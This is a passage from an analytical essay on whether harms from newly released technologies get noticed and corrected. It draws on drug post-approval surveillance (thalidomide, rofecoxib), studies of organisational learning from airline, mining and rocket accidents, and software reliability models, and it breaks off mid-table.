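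A small trial, however, may miss rare harms. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death. RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. At the human death rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, with about a 5% chance of none. A hundred cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover it, while 10,000 would take about six weeks. Engineers may need far fewer miles to find a particular fault, such as software that fails to recognise a cyclist at night, than to measure the death rate.

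Some harms take time to appear, however many people use the product. If the scooter's brake cable rusts through after three winters, selling the scooter to 100,000 people instead of 10,000 won't make it rust sooner, but ten times as many cables will snap in the third winter. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use and learning by waiting in one model, and allows for side effects that appear only after both wide use and enough time.

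Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit, a cap on how far a technology can spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows or wants. The proof applies to technologies whose spread nobody can reverse. To set the actual limit, the regulator still needs an estimate of the danger and of how quickly people will learn about it.

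In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, reversibility can change the advice more than any other factor. If half the sectors would be stuck with the technology after a disaster, their formula for the slower-growing technology gives full adoption after about 43 years. If only 5% would be stuck, it gives about 15 years. Researchers could estimate this share from how many users stopped after past withdrawals and how long they took. For the worst AI failures, there may be no past withdrawals to study.

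Researchers also need to compare the product with what it replaces, starting from the first day of use. If the product is more dangerous at first, they have to weigh the early injuries against only the improvements that would not have come as soon without release.

Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, also assumes that people recognise what caused the harm. In his model, full release of a harmful product always reveals that it is harmful. Suppose instead that people might use the product for a whole period, suffer the damage and never trace it to the product. With a 30% chance of harm, full early release is then worth more than no release only if people would trace the damage to the product at least 47% of the time.

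## Whether harm is noticed: medicines after approval

The first of the seven premises is that somebody notices people are getting hurt and works out why, since learning from use can't begin until then. Medicines are a favourable test of this premise because companies must run trials before selling a new drug, and side-effect reports have been collected internationally since 1968. A harm that goes unnoticed despite these checks would probably also go unnoticed in other fields, where the systems are weaker.

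### Why trials miss harms

Most trials have too few patients to reveal a rare harm. If a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no case is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of n patients is harmed, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death came from the same reasoning.

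Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular injury. The result rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases in the trial is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance of seeing none. A trial would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and doctors might well attribute a single case to chance. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 of them will suffer the injury.

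Real trials are often smaller than this. Yale researchers found that most of the pivotal trials behind American approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* (2017). A harm that takes a year to develop won't appear in a six-month trial, however many patients it enrolls.

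The rule of three works only for injuries that hardly ever happen without the drug. Heart attacks happen anyway, so researchers have to look for extra ones. Suppose 1,500 people take a drug for a year and 1,500 take a placebo, and the drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. There would be about 23 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six even if the drug were harmless. Yet among a million users, this drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, 50 times the number of injuries caused by the rare harm above.

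Trials also tend to leave out the patients most at risk. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data to reduce the risk of adverse events* examines the painkiller rofecoxib. Patients with heart disease had little chance to take part in its trials, but among Western Australians aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines in 2000, 68.8% also took medicines for heart and circulatory disease.

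### How side effects come to light

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company suspects a side effect and writes in. By 2010 the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, held more than nine million of them, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Such a database contains no count of the people who took each drug, so analysts can't calculate a harm rate from it. They check instead whether a drug and an event turn up together more often than they should:

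expected reports = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the event) / all reports

If 2,000 reports in a million mention a drug and 5,000 mention liver failure, about 10 should mention both by coincidence. If 40 do, the ratio of actual to expected reports is 4, and the pair becomes a signal to investigate. To avoid investigating coincidences, Patadia and colleagues counted a signal only when the low end of the ratio's margin of error was at least 2.

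Doctors report only a small share of the side effects they see. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had counted side effects independently and then checked how many had been reported. The median share left unreported was 94%, or 85% for specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Even a conspicuous injury can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of those cases reached the national reporting programme.

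Still, 4% of 674 is 27 reports, which may be more than enough to notice such an unusual injury. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best evidence available in 71% of the withdrawals they studied. Under-reporting does much more damage when the injury looks like ordinary illness. For example, a doctor whose 75-year-old arthritis patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect the painkiller.

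Systems based on medical records don't depend on anyone suspecting a drug. The records show both patients' diagnoses and when they were taking the drug, so an analyst can compare how often a diagnosis appears while patients are taking it and while they aren't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, created one such system, Sentinel, in 2008. By 2016 it covered insurance data on 178 million people. But people who take a drug may be sicker to begin with, so a higher rate of illness among them doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

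### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors soon found that it also relieved morning sickness, and it went on sale in 46 countries. If a woman took it between about the 20th and 36th days after conception, it could stop her baby's limbs from forming properly. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number of children with severe birth defects at over 10,000. Up to 40% of the badly affected babies died in infancy, and many others probably died before birth, so nobody will ever know how many were affected.

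Many of the children had a condition called phocomelia, in which the hands grow almost directly from the shoulders. It had been so rare that doctors noticed the increase and looked for a cause. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, they considered genetics, pollution and nuclear tests before the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the condition to thalidomide in November 1961. William McBride reached the same conclusion independently in Australia. Companies took the drug off the market in Germany and Britain that month and in most of the world by 1962, and the wave of birth defects ended.

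This harm took about four years to spot, even though conditions for spotting it after release were close to ideal. The injury was visible at birth, doctors almost never saw it from other causes, and it disappeared after the drug was withdrawn.

### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. In June 2000 the agency received the results of a trial comparing it with an older painkiller, naproxen. In the trial, 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. The prevailing explanation for the difference was that naproxen protected the heart. The rofecoxib label carried a warning from April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against placebo showed more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months.

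By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) multiply that number by the placebo trial's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients and get a potential 1.3 million victims worldwide. That is probably far too high, because it assumes every user had the risk of a long-term patient. In the team's own British data, the risk rose only after three months of continuous use. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the American toll at about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths.

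The spontaneous reports gave no early warning. Patadia and colleagues found that VigiBase received its first report linking the drug with a heart attack in late 2003 and produced a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. It eventually held 2,422 such reports. About 93% of them described heart attacks from before the withdrawal that people reported only afterwards, prompted by the news.

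Several teams have checked whether medical records would have revealed rofecoxib's harm sooner. Patadia and colleagues found a strong association in European records by the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared each British patient's rofecoxib use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months, and found a signal after two years. Their second comparison, between 3,218 of these patients and 10,745 similar users who had stayed well, took three years to give a clear result. They cite a Danish study that needed 1.5 or 3.5 years, depending on the method.

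The earliest of these dates should be treated with some caution. The European method didn't correct for other differences between users and non-users. Comparing patients with themselves exaggerates the risk when a drug's sales are growing, as rofecoxib's were in its first two years. Analysts would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data. And all these researchers knew which drug and which illness to look at. A system that monitors 1,000 drugs for 100 conditions has 100,000 pairs to check, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms. Acting on a false alarm can also harm patients if they stop taking a drug that was helping them.

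*The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) reports that the rate of admissions for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals was 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale, and that the excess vanished within a month of its withdrawal. The timing is striking, but the drug can hardly explain the whole increase. If rofecoxib doubled the risk, nearly a fifth of the people prone to heart attacks would have had to be taking it at any one time to produce a rise that large. Americans filled about 25 million prescriptions for it in 2001, the peak year, and if each lasted a month, only about two million people were on the drug at once.

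Researchers already had the right result from a trial in 2000, but they did not explain it correctly. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used the records of a large Californian health insurer to test the idea that naproxen protects the heart. They found no such protection, and 59% higher odds of serious heart disease with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar drug. Their records ran only to the end of 2001, but the paper came out in 2005. By Brownstein and colleagues' figures, about three quarters of all American rofecoxib prescriptions date from 2001 or later, after the FDA had received the first trial's results.

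*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* reports that three manufacturers of four drugs, including rofecoxib, paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious side effects.

Certain drugs for irregular heartbeat may have had an even worse record. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that they killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. Patients taking them already had heart trouble, so a sudden death would not have seemed unusual. An early trial of one such drug had recorded nine deaths among patients taking it and one among those on placebo, but nobody published it.

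### How often and how late

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American label) and official safety announcements. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one such event. Only three of the events were withdrawals. Half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval.

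In a larger update, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports safety-related actions for 23.2% of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The study tested whether these actions came sooner after a 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs. Overall, there was no statistically significant difference, but the margin of error was wide enough that the study could have missed a large one. Among drugs with an action in the first five years, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports the researchers' caution that their study can't show whether the law caused this.

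Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach a first safety action, which the researchers link to the small number of people using them. That supports the assumption, central to Gans's model, that wider use reveals harm sooner.

Withdrawals take longer. Onakpoya and colleagues searched the world literature for products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 and measured three delays.

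| Median delay | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the side effect | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The delay before the first report has shortened over the decades, which the researchers attribute largely to better monitoring. But some of the improvement must come from how they built the list. A drug launched in 2003 could be on it only if it was withdrawn within ten years, so the list omits slow discoveries about recent drugs. Among drugs launched after 1960, the delay between the first report and withdrawal didn't consistently shorten, and quicker reports didn't lead to quicker withdrawals, which limits the benefit of noticing a problem sooner.

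None of these studies can measure what share of all harm people eventually trace to its cause, because a drug counts as having no safety problem if nobody has connected its side effects with it. In Gans's example, release was worthwhile only if that share was at least 47%.

The numbers may also get worse for reasons unrelated to drugs. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the division handling safety questions from doctors and the public lost at least three quarters of its staff. The paper warns that detection could slow, though it is too early to measure any effect.

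### Approvals just before a deadline

Some harms that appear after a drug is approved might have been found earlier if the regulator had looked harder. The FDA has had deadlines for its decisions since the 1990s, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008, Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later.

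The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. Carpenter admitted them but said that the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. In the corrected figures, reported in Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later got a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The comparison therefore rests on about 13 affected drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Downing and colleagues, whose sample partly overlaps with Carpenter's, also found nearly twice the rate of safety events after near-deadline approvals. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute a longer 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues.

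Rushing is one explanation. Another is that reviewers finish the easy cases early and are left with the doubtful drugs near the deadline. Two findings fit the second. Downing and colleagues found less than half the usual rate of safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, and Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs with reviews of over 400 days had problems sooner. A fast review may simply mean that the evidence was clear. If so, more time would help only where reviewers could use it to settle a doubt.

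### The cost of approving drugs late

Patients also die while they wait for a drug that would have saved them. These deaths are even harder to notice than rofecoxib's heart attacks, because death certificates list only the disease and no register records people who went without a treatment. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the loss after a 1962 American law required companies to prove that new drugs worked. According to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an advocacy essay from 2026, Peltzman found that the law slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and that it left patients worse off overall. In 1974, William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which medicines reached Americans later than people in other rich countries.

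The essay's best argument is about fatal illness. Regulators usually accept about a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The essay cites a calculation that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is 24% to 28%, because a patient who will soon die has little to lose from a useless drug and a lot to gain from a good one.

These figures are about drugs that fail to work, and they are limited evidence about drugs that injure people who were in no great danger. The lag has also changed since the 1970s. Reviews became much shorter, and the Yale team has found that the FDA now approves drugs faster than its European counterpart. Vinay Prasad, an American cancer doctor, told KFF Health News in 2017 that he favoured streamlining the agency but not cutting corners on evidence of safety and efficacy.

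How much harm waiting does depends mostly on what patients would take in the meantime. Suppose a further two-year trial would reveal a side effect that kills 100 people a year. If the drug saves 1,000 lives a year that nothing else would save, waiting for the trial causes a net 1,800 more deaths. If an older drug works just as well, waiting prevents 200 deaths. Rofecoxib was much closer to the second case, since other painkillers were equally effective, although Merck had developed it to be gentler on the stomach.

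Regulators already make some allowance for this. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour. Downing and colleagues found about twice the rate of later safety events among these drugs as among others. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 needed some later safety action, though for most of them this included an ordinary new warning on the label. Two left the market for safety reasons. Someone with an otherwise untreatable cancer might reasonably accept the added risk, but the women who took thalidomide for morning sickness weren't given that choice, because the advertisements called it completely safe.

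### Who pays for the discovery

This record suggests that surveillance after approval can find a distinctive injury within a few years but is much worse at finding extra cases of a common disease. For rofecoxib, the decisive evidence came from trials, even though tens of millions of people were using the drug. In both cases, early users were harmed before the risk was known, and later patients got most of the benefit from what was learned.

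Not all later patients benefited when a drug was withdrawn. Only 43 of the 462 products in Onakpoya and colleagues' review left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in only one country. African regulators withdrew far fewer products than European regulators did. Some of the drugs may never have been on sale in Africa, but where African countries did act, they usually took longer. In Brazil, where doctors use thalidomide to treat complications of leprosy, some patients have shared their pills with people who didn't know the danger, and women have again given birth to children with thalidomide injuries.

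The United States largely escaped the original disaster because Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor handling the application, refused to approve thalidomide. She worried about reports of nerve damage in patients abroad and the lack of evidence about pregnancy. But the proof that she was right came from harm to children in countries that had released the drug. If every regulator had waited, someone would have had to find the danger another way. Vargesson's account suggests that tests on rabbits might have revealed it, since rabbits are more sensitive to thalidomide than mice, the usual test animal at the time.

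## Whether organisations learn from failures they have seen

Tracing a harm to its cause helps only if someone acts on the finding. The second of the seven premises is that organisations correct the failures they notice and that other organisations learn from them. Management researchers have tested this on the accident records of airlines, rocket launches, coal mines and railways, and most report that organisations learn. But their usual statistical method can produce apparent learning even from random numbers, so some of this evidence is weaker than it looks.

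The method is a regression, which finds the formula that best fits a firm's record:

chance of failure now = a + b × past successes + c × past failures + other factors

The other factors include the firm's size and age, and often the number of failures at other firms. If c is negative, each past failure goes with a lower chance of failing later, and researchers take that as a sign that the firm learned from it. They take a negative coefficient for other firms' failures as a sign that firms learn from each other.

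### What the studies report

*Failing to Learn* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, compared learning from failure with learning from success in rocket launches, which suit the comparison because each one either succeeds or visibly fails. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After a year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

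How thoroughly an organisation investigates a failure can depend on the outcome. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA hardly investigated. The next year the same kind of foam loss destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

Organisations may also learn more from some failures than from others. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight. Airlines with one standard deviation more variety had about 1.7 fewer events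 per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.1. The number of past events mattered much less, as each one was associated with a fall of only 0.04, or about 1% of the average. Repeated failures of the same kind reduced later ones only when each had a single cause.

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might help. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on another plane's engines. Considering the accidents together, managers saw that the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because the airline put so much emphasis on leaving on time. They could have blamed either accident alone on a careless employee.

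The benefit of varied causes appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved instead as the whole industry gained flying experience. They may have learned from their competitors, but better aircraft and stricter regulation would produce the same pattern.

Two other studies examine when firms learn from their own accidents. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, found that American freight railways learned most from their own accidents when their accident rate was close to their target. When the rate was far from the target, they learned less from their own accidents and more from other railways. Kim and Rhee (2017), in *How airlines learn from airline accidents*, report that American airlines improved more when a larger share of the causes lay within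 the airline.

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) analysed fatal accidents at American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to BYU, where Madsen worked, a mine that had a fatal accident was about 85% less likely to have another over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one by 7%, but only for a year.

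The 85% figure is probably based on very few accidents. The data included 938 fatal accidents, and Madsen says that any given mine has one about every 250 years. If the mines that had accidents were otherwise typical, they would be expected to have only seven or eight more fatal accidents in total over the following two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Those mines were probably larger or riskier than most, so the real numbers may be higher, but they are unlikely to be large.

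### How random numbers can look like learning

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that the standard regression can indicate learning where there is none. For example, this can happen when a company launches 12 rockets and every fourth one fails, so that it gets neither better nor worse.

| Launches | Past failures | Past successes before each launch | Results |
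|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | three successes, then a failure |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | three successes, then a failure |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | three successes, then a failure |

Each row ends with a failure because a failure moves the company to the next row. So among launches with the same number of past failures, those with more past successes fail more often, and the best-fitting formula adds 30 percentage points to the chance of failure for each past success. But the company still fails one launch in four throughout. Since it has three successes for every failure, the formula offsets the increase by subtracting 90 points for each past failure. A researcher who took these numbers at face value would conclude that the company learned a great deal from failure, although it learned nothing.

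The even spacing exaggerates the effect, but random spacing doesn't remove it. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In the example they print, each past failure appears to lower the chance of failure by 3.1 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk. Across many such simulations, roughly half the results passed a significance test that only 5% should pass. The test is unreliable here partly because it assumes that the effect of a chance event fades, whereas a running total of failures permanently includes every early piece of bad luck.

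Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants at American hospitals, counting a death within a day as a failure. The standard regression showed strong learning from failure. When they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent learning was twice as strong.

Their remedy is to count only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. In simulations, this method detected learning only where they had built it in. When applied to about 112,000 real transplants, it showed no benefit from past deaths. If anything, risk was slightly higher in the operation after a death, perhaps because the same problem affected both. This is weak evidence against slower learning, since the method would miss improvement at a hospital that changed its procedures six months after a death.

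When the paper won a best-paper award from its journal in 2026, the awards committee, quoted by Strategy Science (2026), went further than Bennett and Snyder. It argued that, without the remedy, we learn more from interviews and field studies than from large samples. Those studies tend to find little learning. For example, Amy Edmondson asked executives how many failures in their organisations truly deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. They said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy, which gives employees good reason to keep quiet about failures.

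### Which findings hold up

Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted the earlier studies, which all depart from the standard formula in some way. The launch study is among the most vulnerable to their criticism, because it counts both past successes and past failures. Its allowance for fading knowledge may reduce the problem, but the contrast between 89% and 34% comes from the same model. The railway study also combines accumulated operations with accumulated accidents.

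Haunschild and Sullivan's main result looks safer, since it concerns the variety of causes and uses only three years of history. However, airlines with more past events also had more varied ones, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of number. Luck could also look like learning, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one even if nobody learns anything. Haunschild and Sullivan reply that luck would have made all kinds of repeated failure appear to decline, not just those with a single cause.

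Coal mines offer a better check because economists have studied them with a different method. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) compared American mines before and after a death between 2000 and 2014, and checked that safety had not already been changing. After a death at a mine, its less serious accidents fell by 14%. Severe accidents did not change significantly, although they may have been too rare to reveal a change. Mines therefore seem to learn from their own deaths, but possibly much less than Madsen's figure suggests.

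Mines responded more strongly to disasters (accidents that killed at least five people) elsewhere in their state. In the second year after a disaster, deaths per hour worked at the other mines were 83% lower and less serious accidents 17% lower. The estimate for deaths is uncertain because only five mines had disasters in the period. The mines also produced 11% less coal per hour, so producing the same amount took about 12% more hours of work. Per unit of coal, deaths still fell 81%, but less serious accidents fell only about 7%. The economists estimated that the lost output cost 2.7 times the value of the added safety.

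### Learning from other firms and from near misses

Bennett and Snyder's main objection applies less to findings about other firms' accidents, because a firm doesn't move to a new row of the table when another firm has an accident. These findings can still be misleading if the whole industry is becoming safer for other reasons.

According to BYU, a fatal accident at one coal mine lowered the risk at every other American mine by 2.5% to 3%. This is much smaller than the 85% reduction at the mine where the accident happened, but it applies to thousands of mines. The country averaged about 39 fatal accidents a year in Madsen's data, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year. The original mine had a yearly risk of 1 in 250, so an 85% reduction that lasts two years and fades over the next three would prevent only about 0.01 accidents in total. It seems implausible that each accident prevents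 another one every year, and the general decline in mining deaths may explain part of the result. But even if the true effect on other mines were a tenth as large, most of the benefit would come from them.

Lessons from one firm's accidents don't reach other firms automatically. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum describe four ways a firm can learn from accidents. It can analyse its own, copy how other firms responded to theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow new rules that regulators write after studying accidents across the industry. The last two require an organisation with a wider view than any single firm has. *No Firm Is an Island* finds that among large airlines worldwide between 1981 and 2011, the rate of learning from failure depended heavily on how strong and active the industry-wide monitoring bodies were.

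But outside pressure doesn't always lead to learning. In the second year after a death at a coal mine, inspections there rose by 23%, but severe accidents did not fall significantly. In a 2004 study of car recalls, Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee found that voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced ones did. Carmakers may investigate a fault more thoroughly when they choose to act, or acting first may just leave the regulator fewer faults to find.

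Airlines also fail to learn from many near misses. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) describes a study by Madsen and colleagues of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They paid much less attention to events such as false alarms, faulty cockpit displays or a plane rolling when it should have been standing still. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights, which gives airlines plenty to learn from but far too many cases to investigate each in depth.

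### Four crashes with the same cause

On most airliners, the crew must extend the flaps, wing panels that add lift at low speed, before taking off. Crews forgot in Detroit in 1987, Dallas in 1988, Medan in Indonesia in 2005 and Madrid in 2008. Each time, the warning alarm also failed, and the plane crashed. The Detroit crash killed 156 people and the Madrid crash 154. Robert Baron, a safety consultant writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that no such crash happened for 17 years after Dallas, but he isn't sure that lessons learned were the reason.

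About two weeks after the first crash, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, advised every airline flying that model to test the alarm before each flight, according to Defense Daily (2009). By May 1988 all American operators had added the test to their checklists. Spanair, which flew the same model, required the test only before the first flight of the day and again if both pilots had left the plane between flights.

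Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, describes the result in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2022). The crew had prepared the plane for take-off, returned to have a fault repaired and then started again, running late. They very likely hadn't tested the alarm, since their checklist didn't require it. The flaps were the last item on another checklist, and the captain interrupted the first officer just before he reached that item.

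There were warnings before the Madrid crash. In June 2007 a similar plane took off from the Spanish island of Lanzarote with its flaps retracted and no alarm sounding, and flew on undamaged. In the two days before the crash, a temperature probe on the Spanair plane overheated on the ground five times. One crew never noticed, and the crews recorded only two of the five cases. A single faulty relay could have both overheated the probe and disabled the alarm, but the mechanics switched off the probe's heater without making that connection.

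It isn't clear whether Spanair forgot the advice from 1987 or never took it in. In 2009 the NTSB, the American accident investigator, worried that some operators no longer knew about a message more than 20 years old. Organisations also lose lessons when people leave. Madsen notes that coal mines lose 37% of their employees a year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those present at an accident would remain after five years. The mine's extra safety had worn off by roughly the same time.

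Success can speed up forgetting. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis simulate firms whose attention to safety rises after a serious failure and then declines. The safest firms in the model have few failures and so learn less from them. The simulation uses no new accident data, but it suggests how a precaution's success might lead a firm to relax it.

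Rules and designs can preserve a lesson after the people who learned it have left. Ten weeks after the Madrid crash, the European regulator required a test of the alarm before every flight. The American regulator only recommended the test, which the NTSB considered insufficient. The NTSB also wanted planes designed so that no single fault could disable the alarm without the crew's knowledge, which would protect even crews who did not know about the Detroit crash.

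Airlines and mines may find it easier to learn from failures than most organisations do. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence of learning comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Even there, firms learn most reliably from serious failures, and the benefit may last only about five years unless someone turns the lesson into a rule or a design. Much of the benefit also goes to firms that didn't have the accident, if someone passes the lesson on. If a developer releases a product early and keeps its incident reports to itself, other firms would lose that benefit.

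## Whether repairs last: software faults and security holes

A software repair doesn't depend on anyone's memory, whereas a coal mine can lose a safety lesson when the miners who learned it leave. Once a programmer has corrected a line of code, every updated copy contains the correction, and software doesn't wear out, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) points out. If the third premise, that repairs last, holds anywhere, it should hold for software, and for individual repairs it mostly does. It is harder to tell whether the whole program gets safer, because programmers keep adding code with new faults and some of their repairs are wrong.

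### How a program could run out of faults

A common model of software reliability, the Goel-Okumoto model, assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, a. People then find faults at a rate proportional to the number left, and b is the constant of proportion. The expected number they have found by time t is:

faults found by time t = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, so a is 1,000, and b is 0.35 a year. Its developers can expect to find 295 faults in the first year, about 500 by the end of the second and 970 by the end of the tenth, with only 13 of those found in the tenth year. Total failures level off at a in this model, whereas they grow without limit under the power law for learning by use.

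The National Research Council, which advises the American government, thinks such models are of limited use for prediction. One problem is that the same program can be reliable for some users and unreliable for others. For example, a payroll program with a fault triggered by the 1,000th employee might run for years without failing at small firms, then fail in its first week at a large one.

The council's main objection is that corrections sometimes introduce further faults. New features do too. Suppose programmers add c new faults a year, and a share w of repairs is wrong, each leaving one fault behind. The number of remaining faults then settles at the level where programmers add as many as they remove:

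remaining faults = c / (b(1 − w))

If developers add 100 new faults a year and a fifth of repairs are wrong, the program's fault count falls from 1,000 to about 357 and stays there. If they add 280 a year, the count never falls below 1,000. Wrong repairs alone do much less damage. Without new code, they lengthen the time needed to remove half the faults from 2 years to about 2.5. Retraining an AI model is more like adding new code, since it can change the system's behaviour everywhere at once.

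A realistic estimate is that about a fifth of software repairs are wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled repairs that developers had made after release to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. They found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs were wrong and had affected users. For faults in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, the figure was 39%. Programmers who had never worked on the file before made 27% of the wrong repairs. This suggests that unfamiliarity is part of the cause, though the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the correct repairs such programmers made.

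A wrong repair can also cause a new fault, whose repair may cause another, as Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. If a fifth of repairs are wrong at each attempt, one fault in 25 needs at least three attempts.

### Most faults hardly ever matter

The model also treats every fault as equally easy to find, which a 1984 study by Ed Adams of IBM showed is far from true. Adams used several years of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used programs to estimate how long a typical user would go before running into each fault. His data, summarised by Cobb and Mills (1990) in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, looked much the same for all nine programs.

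| How often one user would meet the fault | Share of fixes | Share of failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
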